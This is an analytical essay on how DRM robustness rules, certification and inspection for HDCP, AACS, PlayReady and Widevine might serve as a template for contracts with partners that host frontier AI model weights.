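# DRM robustness rules and certification as a template for licensing partners that hold frontier model weights

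## What DRM licences control and why weight partners raise the same problem

Digital rights management (DRM) is the mix of technology and contracts that lets a device play a film or song, or display a book, without giving its owner an unrestricted copy. Ross Anderson explains the basic method in his 2020 textbook chapter *Copyright and DRM*. The distributor encrypts the file, so that a copy is useless without the key, and separately supplies a key locked to one customer, along with a statement of what that customer may do with the file. The distributor then has to rely on the playback software to enforce those terms.

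The player is the weak point because, to show a film, it has to hold the key and the decrypted picture, if only for an instant, in a stranger's home. Rafi, Shepherd and Markantonakis (2023), in *A First Look at Digital Rights Management Systems*, note that phones and tablets are under their owners' full control, which makes the paying customer a potential adversary. Encryption alone does not help much. Hobbyists once competed to publish unprotected versions of PC software as soon as possible after launch, and according to Anderson the industry learned that a scheme survives only if some critical part sits where the customer cannot copy it, whether in a hardware attachment, on a server or, nowadays, in the cloud.

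Developers of large AI models face a similar problem when they place a model on another company's computers. The model is a file that the processors must be able to read in order to run it, and the developer may control neither the building nor the machines. Film studios handled their version of the problem largely by contract. They cannot inspect the players in people's homes, but through a licensor they can decide which companies may build players and how those companies must build them.

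### Who signs, and why

The content owner, usually a studio, holds the copyright and wants its films encrypted. The licensor owns or administers the DRM system and issues its keys. Chip makers build decryption into their processors, and device makers put those chips into televisions, disc players and phones. A service such as Netflix sends out the encrypted films and decides which accounts may watch them. The user buys the device and signs none of the contracts between the others.

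Most of the evidence on how such licences work comes from five DRM systems. CSS (Content Scramble System) protects films on DVD, and AACS (Advanced Access Content System) protects them on Blu-ray. HDCP (High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection), which Intel developed, encrypts the picture between a player and a display, typically through a cable. PlayReady is Microsoft's system for streamed video, present in Windows and in many smart televisions and set-top boxes. Google's Widevine is the main system on Android phones, and Rafi and colleagues put its reach at five billion devices.

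A licensor can be a single company, as with PlayReady and Widevine, or a joint body. AACS LA's *AACS Adopter Agreement* (2022) lists eight founders: Disney, Warner Bros., Sony, Panasonic, Toshiba, Intel, IBM and Microsoft. The body that binds manufacturers was therefore founded partly by manufacturers. The DVD Copy Control Association, which licenses CSS, seems to have a similar make-up. Kaleidescape, a company that the association sued, describes it as a corporation that the six major studios control together with the largest electronics and computer companies.

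Television makers have little interest of their own in restricting what their customers do, and Anderson recalls that the computer industry resisted DRM until Hollywood and the music companies forced it through. Manufacturers agree to these terms because they need device keys, secrets without which a product cannot decrypt protected content. In Digital Content Protection's *HDCP License Agreement* (2024), the standard contract for HDCP, device key sets are "required in order for Licensed Products to operate". The licensor issues them only to companies that have signed the agreement, which also licenses the trade secrets and patents that a working product needs. A manufacturer that refuses can still build a television, but the set will not show an HDCP-protected film.

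The keys are cheap. An "adopter", the contract's word for a licensee, pays Digital Content Protection 15,000 dollars a year, plus 15,000 dollars for an order of one million key sets, or one and a half cents a set. The licensor may raise the annual fee only in line with its own costs. The adopter's more important obligation is to accept the rules, and the licensor can ask for this because studios have already encrypted the films that people want to watch.

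DRM licences also restrict suppliers further up the supply chain. A chip or software module that implements only part of AACS must not be able to decrypt a film by itself, or even with keys added, and its maker may pass it only to other signatories or approved resellers. Digital Content Protection requires sellers of most HDCP components to check, immediately before delivery, that the buyer holds a licence. Both licensors supply imitation keys for development, so that engineers can build and test a product before they handle anything secret. The imitation HDCP keys do not work with devices on sale.

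DRM licences also govern how licensees handle real keys on their own premises. An HDCP adopter must keep its keys either in a locked safe, with a register that employees sign on entering and leaving, or in encrypted, password-protected storage that records every access. Only staff with an absolute need may see the keys, and the adopter must give their names to the licensor, Digital Content Protection, beforehand. If the adopter discovers an unauthorised disclosure, it must notify the licensor in writing at once. These duties apply to a company that holds another company's secret on its own site, as a company hosting somebody else's AI model also does.

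Statute gives the contracts some support. In the United States, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 prohibits circumventing the technical protection of copyrighted works, and Rafi and colleagues report that claims under this ban had come up in nearly 50 reported federal cases by 2016. A company that extracts a key instead of signing a licence to get one therefore takes a legal risk as well as a technical one.

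### Compliance rules and robustness rules

DRM licences usually divide their requirements into compliance rules and robustness rules, as Microsoft's *PlayReady Compliance and Robustness Rules (CR&RRs)* does. Compliance rules set out how a product must behave, including which rights a user can receive, when those rights expire, which outputs may carry the picture, and what a device may do with keys and decrypted content. Robustness rules set out how well the product must protect its secrets and functions against unauthorised use and attack.

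A television illustrates the difference between compliance and robustness rules. Under the HDCP compliance rules, a display may not copy a decrypted film, except to hold a frame in memory for as long as a freeze-frame requires. A television that recorded films to an internal disk would break this rule even if nobody could tamper with it. Under the HDCP robustness rules, the set may not contain a switch, button or service menu that somebody could use to defeat the protection. A television with compliant playback software that never records anything would still break the robustness rules if a repair menu, reachable from the remote control, sent the unencrypted picture to an open socket.

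Robustness is harder to specify in a contract than what a device may do. Anyone can check whether a television records, but there is no natural unit for how hard it is to attack, and an attacker with enough money and equipment will defeat almost any consumer product. The HDCP rules therefore define the required resistance in terms of the tools an attacker would need.

DRM systems label compliance and robustness rules slightly differently. AACS LA treats its robustness rules as part of its compliance rules, while Digital Content Protection puts the two in separate exhibits and calls a product "Compliant" only if it satisfies both. The distinction also matters for AI models, because a partner could keep a promise to run a model only for approved customers, which is a compliance rule, and still have an intruder or a dishonest employee copy it. A robustness rule would require the partner to make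 the file hard for such people to copy.

### Device keys, protected hardware and attestation

Publishers include a block of encrypted data, called the media key block, on each Blu-ray disc. The player uses its device keys and part of that block to calculate the media key, which it needs to decrypt the film. A publisher can change the block on later discs so that a particular device key no longer yields the media key, which lets the licensor cut off a compromised player. HDCP also uses individual keys. Every display must carry a unique set, so the licensor can revoke one leaked set without affecting other displays.

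In streaming, "licence" can mean either the contract between companies or a small encrypted message that carries the key to one film. Rafi and colleagues describe how Widevine delivers this message. The app on the phone fetches the encrypted film from a distribution network. A decryption module on the phone then composes an encrypted request, which the app forwards to the licence server. The server authenticates the player and sends back the message with the key. Another component on the phone opens the message, decrypts the film and passes the picture to the video hardware. In the most secure version of Widevine, the chip maker writes this last component, so the studio depends on the quality of work by a company the viewer never deals with.

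The component runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the processor isolated from the main operating system. The isolation is meant to stop someone who has taken over the phone's operating system from reading the keys. Microsoft's *PlayReady DRM* describes hardware protection on Windows 10 that covers the decrypted video as well as the keys. A device without a TEE has to hide its secrets in disguised software, and studios generally trust it with less.

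PlayReady uses certificates so that the sender of a key can first check what kind of remote machine will receive it. Microsoft's *Glossary and Abbreviations* defines a certificate as a digitally signed document that grants privileges to a device or revokes them, and a finished product's certificate also states a security level. It certifies a type of product, much as type approval does for a car.

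Remote attestation goes further by reporting the state of an individual machine when asked. As the machine starts, its hardware records cryptographic fingerprints of the software it loads. On request, the hardware signs this record with a key that traces back to the chip maker. The party that holds the decryption key checks the signature, compares the fingerprints with those of software it has approved, and releases the key only if they match. An altered program produces a different fingerprint, so the machine doesn't receive the key. The method can still fail if approved software contains flaws, or if someone extracts the chip's signing key and forges the report.

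### Model weights and three kinds of partner

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's consent and outside any limits the developer places on its own service. Even a model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up only one terabyte and fits on an ordinary portable drive. As with a film, encryption protects the file in storage and in transit, but the processors ordinarily need the decrypted numbers whenever the model answers a question.

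Whether a partner can copy the weights depends on where the weights are stored and who administers the machines. A company with query access sends questions to the model and receives answers, while the weights stay with the developer or its host. Anderson wrote in 2008 that selling software as an online service "may be the ultimate copyright protection", since the customer cannot buy the program, keep an old version or use it offline. He observes that most of the software industry has since moved to that model. A company with only query access may misuse the answers, but it has no copy of the weights to leak. It is therefore not a weight partner, and robustness rules for its computers would not protect the weights.

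Cloud companies already host weights for developers. Under developer-administered hosting, the weights sit in a partner's data centre, but the developer's staff install the software, hold the administrator accounts and decide when to release decryption keys. The partner supplies the building, the power, the network and usually the hardware. Its employees may have no password to the system, but they can still walk up to the machine. The developer's open questions are therefore mostly about physical security, along with any low-level software the partner still controls.

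Under partner-administered hosting, the partner's staff also run the machines. After delivering the weights, the developer learns what happens to them only through the partner's reports, inspections or hardware attestation. Of the three arrangements, this is the most similar to DRM, where the disc player is in a stranger's home.

The comparison is an inference from the DRM contracts, and the resemblance is imperfect. AI developers have not adopted such a scheme. In it, a developer would be both content owner and licensor, and the weight partner would be the adopter. But a television maker no longer controls its product after selling it, and its robustness rules are meant to stop the buyer, who never signed anything. A partner that administers its own machines is both manufacturer and owner. This helps the developer because the contract binds the organisation best placed to leak the file,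 but it also means that the people who build the defences work alongside the people the defences are supposed to stop. The HDCP terms on safes, access records and named employees may therefore be a closer model for a data centre than the rules for televisions.

Scale differs too, this time in the developer's favour. Widevine runs on billions of devices whose owners the studios do not know, so the studios could not inspect them in people's homes. Frontier weights need large, expensive machines at fixed addresses, and a developer knows its hosting partners, so it can send an inspector to their data centres.

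Over decades, DRM licensors have developed certification, graded access to content, key revocation, damages fixed in advance and written standards for resistance to tampering. The question is which of these would carry over to companies that host frontier weights, and whether the answer changes when the partner rather than the developer administers the machines.

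## Robustness rules: how resistance to attack is written down

Resistance to attack has no natural unit, so DRM licensors break the duty to keep a player secure into parts. For each item worth protecting, they state what an attacker must not be able to do with it and which tools the manufacturer should assume the attacker has. Engineers can then check a design against that description before anyone attacks the product.

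### Grading the attacker by tools

The PlayReady rules divide an attacker's tools into four classes: widely available tools, specialised tools, professional software tools and professional hardware tools. Microsoft defines these classes in a separate document. The AACS licence for Blu-ray also uses the terms "widely available" and "specialized", and AACS LA gives examples that show how sophisticated such tools are, though PlayReady's wording may differ in detail.

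Widely available tools are general-purpose items that anyone can buy at a reasonable price, such as screwdrivers, clips and soldering irons. Specialised tools are also easy to buy but are made for electronics or programming. AACS LA's examples include debuggers, decompilers and devices that read and rewrite memory chips. A debugger lets a programmer pause a running program and inspect its memory, and a decompiler turns a finished program back into something close to source code.

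Microsoft's public glossary defines professional software tools as those that mainly people "of professional skill and training" would use, such as disassemblers, loaders, patchers and software versions of in-circuit emulators. An in-circuit emulator replaces a processor on a circuit board so that an engineer can watch and control what happens there. AACS LA does not separate professional software from professional hardware, but its examples are laboratory equipment: physical in-circuit emulators, systems for taking chips apart, and logic analysers, which record the signals passing between chips.

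Price, availability and training determine a tool's class, and all three change. A logic analyser that only laboratories can afford may later sell to hobbyists, arguably making it a specialised tool without any amendment to the contract. The boundaries between classes are also debatable. AACS LA counts decompilers as specialised tools, while Microsoft lists disassemblers, which do a simpler version of the same job, as professional tools.

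Both licensors' definitions of professional tools exclude anything a supplier provides only under a non-disclosure agreement, which would seem to cover a chip maker's confidential diagnostic equipment. They also exclude tools made specifically to break the protection. AACS LA calls these "circumvention devices" and excludes them from every class of tool. Without that exclusion, a manufacturer could be in breach as soon as someone published a program designed to break its player's protection.

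The licensors then attach one of two standards to each class. The protection must be one that "cannot be defeated or circumvented" with weaker tools, and that can be defeated "only with difficulty" with stronger ones. Nobody can prove in advance that a product meets the first standard, but a single successful attack with a debugger proves that it doesn't and gives the licensor definite evidence in a dispute. The second standard is much looser. Neither AACS LA's rules nor Microsoft's checklist for component makers sets a minimum number of hours or a minimum cost for an attack, so competent engineers could disagree about whether a product passes.

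### One content key, followed through the checklist

Microsoft's checklist covers SL3000, the PlayReady grade reserved for devices with hardware protection. Chip makers and other component suppliers complete it before passing their parts to device makers. Each row cites an underlying rule, and the early rows also name a review method, usually reading the architecture and code. Many later rows list only "Etc." as the method. If the checklist and the licence documents differ, the licence documents prevail.

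The content key is the secret that decrypts the film. It is short, typically 16 bytes, and arrives on the device encrypted in the licence message, along with terms such as the two-day rental limit that Microsoft gives as an example. The device must decrypt the key before it can play the film, and row CA-2.2 of the checklist covers what happens to the key after that.

That row covers "application secrets". They may sit in one continuous stretch of readable memory only while the device is using them to decrypt content or other keys. Code outside the TEE, the isolated part of the processor, must not have access to them. The row does not name content keys, but Microsoft's glossary counts symmetric keys in an application's working memory as application secrets. A content key is a symmetric key, so the row appears to apply to it. On that reading, a readable content key may exist only inside the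 TEE, and in one piece only while it is in use.

Row CPR-2.1 requires that nobody be able to discover the key, reveal it or use it without authority by means of widely available tools, specialised tools, professional software tools or "any software running outside" the TEE. The ban on unauthorised use matters because someone who could make the device decrypt films on request would have much of the key's value without seeing it. Similarly, an intruder who can run a model but not copy it has much of the model's value.

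The wording about software outside the TEE also closes a gap in the definitions. A purpose-built cracking program does not count as a professional software tool, but it is software, so the key must withstand it if it runs outside the TEE.

Row CPR-2.2 covers professional hardware tools and requires only that the key be difficult to extract with them. Microsoft suggests penetration tests here as well as reviews of the architecture and code, but the template gives the test tools only as "XYZ". A chip therefore satisfies the content-key rows if no program outside the TEE can reach the key and a well-equipped laboratory would find it difficult to extract. A reviewer can check much of the software requirement by tracing every path the key takes, but assessing the hardware requirement depends more on judgement.

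### Assets with a different standard

Microsoft's rules for several other assets in the player differ from the content-key standard in the act they prohibit, the tools they cover, or both.

| Asset | What the attacker must not do | Must withstand | Need only be difficult with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content keys | Discover, reveal or use them | Widely available, specialised and professional software tools; any software outside the TEE | Professional hardware tools |
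| Decrypted video in transmission | Intercept it | Widely available, specialised and professional software tools | Professional hardware tools, judged by a typical consumer |
| Root public keys | Replace them | Same as content keys | Professional hardware tools |
| Confidential information | Learn it | Widely available tools | Specialised tools and both professional classes |

Row CA-2.1 adds a rule about where decrypted video can go. It prohibits placing the video outside the TEE or letting code outside the TEE read it, however strong the attacker's tools are. This is easier to test than a rule about how difficult an attack must be, because a reviewer only has to find out where the video goes.

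Finished products use Microsoft's root public key to determine which signatures to trust. The key is not secret, so an attacker gains nothing by reading it, but one who replaced it with his own could make the player accept documents that Microsoft never signed. The row therefore prohibits replacing the key and lists the same tools as for content keys.

Confidential information gets the weakest protection. An attacker must not be able to uncover it with a screwdriver, but may be able to with a debugger, provided the work is difficult. Microsoft gives no reason in the checklist, but the likely one is that knowing how a player works is not enough to decrypt a film.

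Microsoft's requirements differ even between two kinds of clock. Some devices only detect that a user has set the clock back, for instance to prolong a rental, and they must protect the last recorded time against widely available and specialised tools. Devices with a secure clock, which the user cannot set, must also protect its state against professional software tools and any software outside the TEE.

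### The AACS version

The robustness rules in Exhibit E of the AACS Adopter Agreement work in the same way, but set a single level of protection for "core functions", which include encryption, decryption, authentication and keeping secret values secret. An attacker must not be able to defeat a core function merely with widely available or specialised tools, and must find it difficult with professional ones. The list of secret values includes the title key, AACS's equivalent of the content key, and intermediate values that a player derives from a listed secret.

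AACS requires only that the title key be difficult for an engineer with professional software to extract, while SL3000 requires that the same engineer be unable to extract the content key. Microsoft's *Product Overview* connects the company's move to stronger hardware protection with content owners' requirements for video above high definition and for early releases. The stricter standard is plausible only with such hardware, since a manufacturer can hardly promise that a player hiding its keys in ordinary software will withstand every professional software tool.

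AACS LA gives manufacturers more detail about construction. A software player must disguise its code and check its own integrity, so that a modified program can be expected to stop decrypting. For hardware, AACS LA suggests soldering a component instead of putting it in a socket, fixing it with epoxy, or checking the signature on new firmware when the machine starts. Many of these duties concern design. The maker must build the product in a manner "clearly designed to effectively frustrate" tampering, and a tester can judge that from drawings and code. The standard for core functions also depends on whether the product resists attack, although AACS LA asks only for a "reasonable method".

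Device keys need extra protection. A manufacturer must either renew them proactively or use a method designed to prevent anyone from discovering them "solely using electronically distributable means". A manufacturer that chooses the second option must tie the keys to a single device and isolate them from ordinary programs, for example inside a secure processor. The wording seems intended to prevent attacks that one person writes and everybody else downloads. A device key is also more valuable to an attacker than a title key, because it can help open many different discs until the licensor revokes it.

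The rules for decrypted video depend on whether it is compressed. Compressed video, which is small enough to copy conveniently, must not appear unencrypted on an internal connection that users can reach. Uncompressed digital video may travel over such a connection if the player lowers the video's resolution or makes the video reasonably secure from interception.

### Keeping up with attackers

Attackers' tools improve, so a fixed rule would gradually lose its value. AACS LA can amend its rules, but it has to give manufacturers 30 days' notice. After the notice period, they have up to 18 months to comply if the change requires a material alteration to a product's design or manufacture. Otherwise they have 90 days, unless AACS LA allows longer.

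If AACS LA announced a change on 1 January, the notice period would end at the end of that month. Manufacturers would have until about the start of May to make minor changes, and until the end of July the following year if a redesign was needed. Even if the change was minor, they could keep selling units until that July if they had finished them in the ordinary course of business before the notice period ended.

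Players that have already left the factory are largely exempt from newer rules. A maker that updates an old player's software need not make the player meet them unless the update in effect creates a new product. But if the update replaces a device key, the maker must also install the earlier updates designed for that player. For products whose AACS functions a customer activates later, the maker can make the required changes at activation, up to eight years after it first distributed the model.

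Manufacturers have some protection against expensive amendments. AACS LA may not materially raise the cost or complexity of products unless it and the founding companies conclude that this is necessary to protect content. AACS LA also may not unreasonably reject a proposal from a majority of adopters, numbering at least ten, if the proposal meets the agreement's conditions on matters such as security and compatibility.

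A separate clause, headed "Advance of Technology", covers products that met the rules when they first shipped but would fail them under new circumstances, even if AACS LA has not changed the rules. Once the manufacturer knows of those circumstances or has received notice of them, it has 18 months to stop distributing the product and switch to one that complies. Because the tool classes are based on price, a player that was only difficult to break with professional equipment might no longer comply if that equipment became cheap enough to count as specialised. The clause does not recall players already in people's homes.

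The texts change slowly. Exhibit E has a revision date of November 2012, although the agreement that contains it dates from May 2022. Microsoft's *Robustness Rules for PlayReady Products* (2024) is a download page for a file dated October 2017. Old wording is less of a problem when the definitions change with the market, but that doesn't shorten the 18-month grace periods. Those periods suit manufacturers with stock to sell and chips to redesign. A data centre that holds model weights can often install new software much faster, so a developer would have little reason to copy them except for hardware.

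### The typical consumer as benchmark

For some assets, Microsoft defines "only with difficulty" by what a "typical consumer" could do. Such a person, with or without instructions, should not be able to succeed with professional hardware tools without risking serious damage to the product or personal injury. This test applies to intercepting decrypted video and to tampering with the TEE's code, secure clock and start-up process, among other things. The content-key row does not include the test, so it leaves difficulty undefined.

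AACS LA also refers to a typical consumer, but for lesser assets and weaker tools. It assumes widely available tools and applies the test to uncompressed digital video on accessible connections and to the watermark that players look for in a film's soundtrack. The standard for title keys and device keys does not refer to a typical consumer. A similar idea appears in the rule for analogue connectors inside a player, where AACS LA presumes that a connector gives users no easy access if reaching it would risk damaging the product.

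The PlayReady test is stricter for including consumers with instructions, because that covers an owner who follows a published guide. But a trained engineer is still not a typical consumer. On a literal reading, a product could pass even if a specialist can open it in an afternoon, as long as an ordinary owner would probably wreck it.

According to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft DRM Hack Could Allow Movie Downloads From Popular Streaming Services*, the researcher Adam Gowdiak found, after several months of work, PlayReady weaknesses that could let rogue subscribers download films. His laboratory, Security Explorations, reports that Microsoft confirmed an apparent incident "below its robustness bar" involving set-top boxes of the broadcaster Canal+. If the laboratory's own account is right, a product that an expert breaks is not always excused under the consumer test.

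The deeper weakness is that one expert can supply everybody else. Digital Trends reported AACS LA's confirmation that someone had extracted title keys for HD DVD, a disc format that competed with Blu-ray, and that people had spread the keys over the internet and used them to decode films. AACS LA described the attack as limited to specific implementations, but the people who used the keys didn't need the skill to extract them. When keys can spread this way, what an average owner can do with a logic analyser is a poor guide to the losses. *ECP Spec v1.3*, from the studios' research organisation MovieLabs, was likewise meant to reduce piracy problems that "current practices" did not adequately address.

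The benchmark is still defensible for films. Manufacturers have to pay for protection in every cheap player they sell, a stolen title key exposes only one title, and the licensor can cut off a compromised device key on later discs. Most of these reasons do not apply to model weights. A single theft gives away the whole model, and the likely thieves include states and organised criminals who can afford professional hardware and would be willing to ruin a server to get the file. The exclusion for confidential tools would be particularly unsuitable, because a partner's engineers or hardware supplier may have those tools.

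A developer could nevertheless keep the form of the SL3000 rows, which specify an asset, a prohibited act, an attacker and a standard. No published DRM rule does this for model weights, so the developer would have to write the details. One row might require that no software outside the protected part of the processor, including software the partner's own administrators install, can read the weights. Another might require resistance to a skilled team with the hardware vendor's diagnostic tools and a week alone with the machine, rather than to a typical consumer.

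## Certification and inspection: who checks, and what a pass is worth

Once a licensor has specified how well a player must resist attack, someone has to check the players that manufacturers build. AACS LA relies mainly on approved laboratories to test Blu-ray players, although it lets some manufacturers test their own. Google approves Widevine devices, often after a contracted laboratory has tested them. Microsoft leaves it to the companies that make PlayReady devices and their components to assess the devices. An AI developer that used one of these arrangements for its hosting partners would need to know how much each kind of approval reveals about security.

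### How AACS LA tests a player

AACS LA certifies designs rather than model numbers. Two players with different names and cases count as one "implementation" if they handle AACS in the same way, but a single model counts as several if its chips come from vendors with different designs. A manufacturer can therefore submit one sample, the "test unit", and sell every product that complies in materially the same way.

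The manufacturer takes the sample to an Authorized Certification Entity, a laboratory that AACS LA has approved, or invites the laboratory to its premises. The laboratory uses AACS LA's test plan and tools, such as test discs. Each test must be objective and reproducible and end in a pass or a fail. AACS LA must describe the tests in enough detail for a manufacturer to run them without help.

Along with the sample, the manufacturer submits a yes-or-no questionnaire on how it has implemented the compliance rules. The checklist for CI Plus, a system that protects pay television received through plug-in modules, is a public example of such a form. The checklist starts with whether the licensee has read the rules, then covers whether it has built the product without switches, buttons or jumpers that could defeat the protection (CI Plus, 2019). A manufacturer can answer falsely, but AACS LA may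 withdraw its approval if the questionnaire contained material misrepresentations.

If the sample passes and the answers are satisfactory, the laboratory issues an "Acknowledgement of Compliance Testing" and sends AACS LA a copy. Once testing is compulsory, a manufacturer may not sell a new player to the public without this acknowledgement.

If the sample fails, the laboratory must state in writing which requirements the manufacturer missed. The manufacturer can correct the product and resubmit it, or demand arbitration against AACS LA within 30 days. A single arbitrator with at least 15 years of relevant experience hears the case in New York and tries to finish within a month. The manufacturer has the burden of proof, and the loser pays the costs. The arbitrator may decide only whether the product and the answers meet AACS LA's criteria, so a manufacturer cannot win by showing that its player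 is secure in a way the tests do not measure.

AACS LA can add tests when an attack exposes a gap in the old ones, but it must first allow 30 days for comment. Much like a rule change, a new test then takes effect after 90 days, or up to 18 months if products need a redesign. Until then, a laboratory could pass players with a weakness that is widely known in the industry.

### Self-testing and the safe harbour

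Once a manufacturer has passed a laboratory's test, it may run the same test itself on later products. It sends the results to a laboratory, which confirms them, carries out any remaining tests and issues the acknowledgement. If the results or the questionnaire turn out to be wrong, the manufacturer must go back to a laboratory before it can test its own products again.

Manufacturers must normally use a laboratory for new tests too. But a manufacturer that has already had to use one for an earlier new test within the past 18 months may run the latest test itself. Since AACS LA can introduce new tests in response to attacks, the tests that matter most for security may be among those that manufacturers run themselves.

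The main reason to pay a laboratory anyway is the "Limited Safe Harbor" clause. Neither AACS LA nor a studio can obtain damages or an injunction under the agreement for aspects of a player that a laboratory has tested and passed. This protection does not cover aspects that the manufacturer tested under the self-certification rules.

Suppose a laboratory checks that a player lowers the picture's resolution on an analogue output when the disc requires it, and the player passes. A studio later discovers that the test missed a playback mode that outputs the full-resolution picture. The studio probably cannot recover damages. But if someone extracts the player's device keys, and no test covered how the player stores them, the manufacturer can still face a claim. The manufacturer's "yes" in the questionnaire doesn't protect it, because AACS LA ties the safe harbour to the tests alone. The safe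 harbour clause covers only damages and injunctions, and does not mention revoking the player's keys.

A manufacturer largely keeps the safe harbour if a laboratory passes its player in error. AACS LA has to notify the manufacturer and give it a commercially reasonable period for a new test. Units it distributed before the notice remain protected. Units it distributes during the retest period are also protected, provided it takes reasonable steps to correct or reduce the fault.

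Manufacturers can also apply to become certifiers, which lets them issue acknowledgements for their own players and keep the safe harbour, provided they send AACS LA the results and the questionnaire. AACS LA may audit a manufacturer's acknowledgements and revoke its certifier status for material inaccuracies. An in-house test therefore gives a manufacturer full protection if it has certifier status, but none if it merely self-certifies. On a literal reading, AACS LA cannot withdraw an acknowledgement that a manufacturer with certifier status gave itself through an honest mistake, because the clause on errors covers only third-party certifiers.

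Manufacturers have taken up this option. AACS LA's directory of approved certifiers, *AACS ACEs*, lists Sony and Pioneer alongside the testing companies BluFocus and Eurofins Digital Testing. Eurofins is listed only for the original AACS. That leaves three certifiers for AACS2, the newer system that protects Ultra HD Blu-ray, and only BluFocus is not also a player manufacturer. Sony makes players, may certify them and, as a founder of AACS LA, also has a part in running the licensing body.

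### When testing became compulsory

Under the agreement, testing becomes compulsory for a manufacturer only 30 days after AACS LA notifies it that a certifier is available. Players already on sale must enter testing by then but can stay on the market unless they fail.

The duty to certify players depended on the approval of certifiers, which seems to have taken about eight years for the original Blu-ray format. The format's own content-protection rules for players date from November 2006, but Pioneer set up its certification service in 2014, and BluFocus (2016) gives the same year for its approval. The directory does not give the date on which AACS LA notified manufacturers, but new players probably needed certification from 2014 or soon afterwards.

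Players did undergo some tests before then, under a separate licence for the disc format. According to the Blu-ray Disc Association's *ROM Content Protection*, new models had to be verified from May 2008, which included checking that they refused film discs without a marker called the BD-ROM Mark. The association also planned to verify that players refused commercial films without AACS files, once test discs were available. It left the robustness of the AACS software and hardware entirely to the AACS licence. So for years, outsiders may have checked which discs a player accepted but not how well it hid its keys.

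The requirements are clearer for Ultra HD Blu-ray. In a 2018 filing with the US Copyright Office, AACS LA said that film companies had insisted on much stronger protection for Ultra HD. It spent two years developing AACS2 and launched it in September 2015 with separate licences and robustness rules. AACS LA's page for prospective licensees, *License AACS*, lists testing by a certifier and a "two-step robustness consultation" with an Authorized Robustness Consultant as requirements.

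The consultant assesses a player's security, while the certifier tests its compliance. The first consultant was Farncombe, a digital video consultancy, and Advanced Television's *Farncombe to assess AACS2 security for UHD Blu-ray* (2015) described the role as new to Blu-ray. By adding the role, AACS LA implicitly accepted that pass/fail tests were not enough to judge resistance to attack. A consultation probably leaves more room for judgement, and so for disagreement, than a test.

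### PlayReady: assessment by the maker

For PlayReady's SL3000 grade, Microsoft divides the assessment between the chip or component supplier and the device maker. The supplier must review the security of its hardware and firmware, either itself or through an outside test house. It must also hand over the completed SL3000 checklist, because the device maker might be unable to examine features so deep inside the chip.

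The device maker then builds a product around the chip, such as a television, and runs additional tests. If it concludes that the finished television meets the rules, it may ship it with an SL3000 certificate. It does not need an outside test house, and Microsoft says device makers "are not required to communicate their tests to anyone". A television can therefore reach the grade Microsoft designed for premium Hollywood films without any independent engineer examining the chip or the finished set.

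Self-assessment is cheap and quick, and the device maker knows its own product best. The maker also remains bound by the rules, whatever the result. A studio or streaming service could presumably ask for more evidence before it supplies its most valuable films. But a maker that misunderstands a rule will probably make the same mistake in its tests, and no one else is required to review them.

Other licensors reduce this risk by requiring records. Licences for DTCP2, which protects video sent between devices in the home, require a completed verification list for each implementation. According to a clause that Law Insider reproduces from several of these licences, the list may not cover everything a compliant product needs. CI Plus' *Robustness Checklist for ECP Devices* (2018) asks makers of devices with enhanced protection whether they have prepared records for an independent expert to review,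 and whether they can supply such records within 30 days, as the licence requires. The maker still assesses its own product, but it knows that an expert may read the assessment.

### Widevine: approval through contracted laboratories

Google authorises outside companies, known as third-party labs, to take manufacturers through Widevine certification. One of them, the security company Irdeto, describes the steps in *Widevine 3PL Services*. The manufacturer registers the device, and engineers then integrate Widevine's decryption module with its chip and operating system. The lab runs the test plan and submits the device to Widevine for approval. The lab can also supply the device keys and support the manufacturer during production. Irdeto claims to have certified more than 1,000 device models and issued over a billion keys.

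Unlike a PlayReady device maker, a manufacturer that goes through this process has to submit its product to an outside lab. But the lab's independence is limited. Irdeto sells integration and testing as one service and advertises faster approval, so it has a commercial reason to pass devices. A lab that helped build the protection may also overlook its own mistakes. Google must also approve the device, but how much security this adds depends on whether Google repeats any of the tests or only reads the results.

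Google also runs a programme called Certified Widevine Implementation Partner, whose name suggests something similar. Widevine describes it as optional training for third parties on subjects such as packaging video, Android and business rules. The certificate shows that a company has completed the training, not that a particular television protects its keys. Irdeto displays this badge next to its accreditation as a lab, so a customer could easily confuse the two.

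### Inspection after sale

Certification covers a sample that the manufacturer chose, usually before the product goes on sale, so AACS licences also provide for later inspection. AACS LA and the larger studios and manufacturers may buy a player on the open market and examine it. AACS LA or a studio can take further steps if it reasonably believes that an implementation breaks the agreement. To qualify, a studio must be a founder or have sold at least $5 million worth of AACS-protected content in the previous year.

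The party that suspects a breach pays for the inspection and names an independent expert, whom the manufacturer may not unreasonably reject. Under a confidentiality agreement, the manufacturer gives the expert a sample, the service manual and any other details the expert needs. These can include block diagrams and object code (the form of a program that a processor runs), but not source code or the files that describe a chip's circuits. The manufacturer may dispute the expert's conclusions. Nobody can use the procedure on the same implementation twice.

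Manufacturers have good reason to want these limits, since the company requesting the inspection may be a competitor. But the limits make a thorough security review difficult. The expert receives the object code but may not decompile it, even though the AACS robustness rules assume that an attacker may own a decompiler. The licensor also gets only one inspection per design, while attackers can keep trying for years. If a dispute reaches court, the expert may play a larger role under a protective order, but the keys may already be public by then.

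An AI developer could not copy this part of the licence closely. Data centres are not sold at retail like consumer devices, so the developer would need a contractual right to enter the partner's building and examine the machines. A single inspection would also be of little use, because the partner's staff, software and access rights change even when the hardware does not. The developer could, however, ask for source code as a condition of delivering the weights.

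### What a pass is worth

Pass/fail tests work well for behaviour. A player either refuses a disc without the right files or plays it, and two laboratories should get the same result. When AACS LA co-manager Don Leake welcomed BluFocus as a certifier for Ultra HD players, he gave interoperability, the ability to play a disc on different players, as the reason for compliance testing. When he welcomed Farncombe, the robustness consultant, he spoke instead about content security. The "only with difficulty" standard for robustness is too loose to test reproducibly.

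Some kinds of resistance, however, can be measured. Chips can leak information about their keys through the time they take or the power they use. The studios' specification from MovieLabs requires resistance to attacks that exploit these leaks with a "commercially viable level of effort", and testing to establish that resistance. It suggests statistical analysis of a chip's signals and mentions the number of recorded measurements as a unit of effort. A laboratory could therefore report that it found no usable leak after a stated number of measurements. That is much more informative than a "yes" in a questionnaire, but it covers only attacks the laboratory already knows how to test.

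Payment terminals are a useful comparison because, by 2008, banks and card companies had for years required certification of their physical security. In *Thinking Inside the Box*, Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson (2008) examined two widely used certified models, the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme, and found that an attacker with basic technical skills and cheap equipment could obtain card details and PINs from both. Most of the individual protections worked as intended, but the designers had combined physical, cryptographic and procedural measures in ways that left weaknesses, which certification had not caught.

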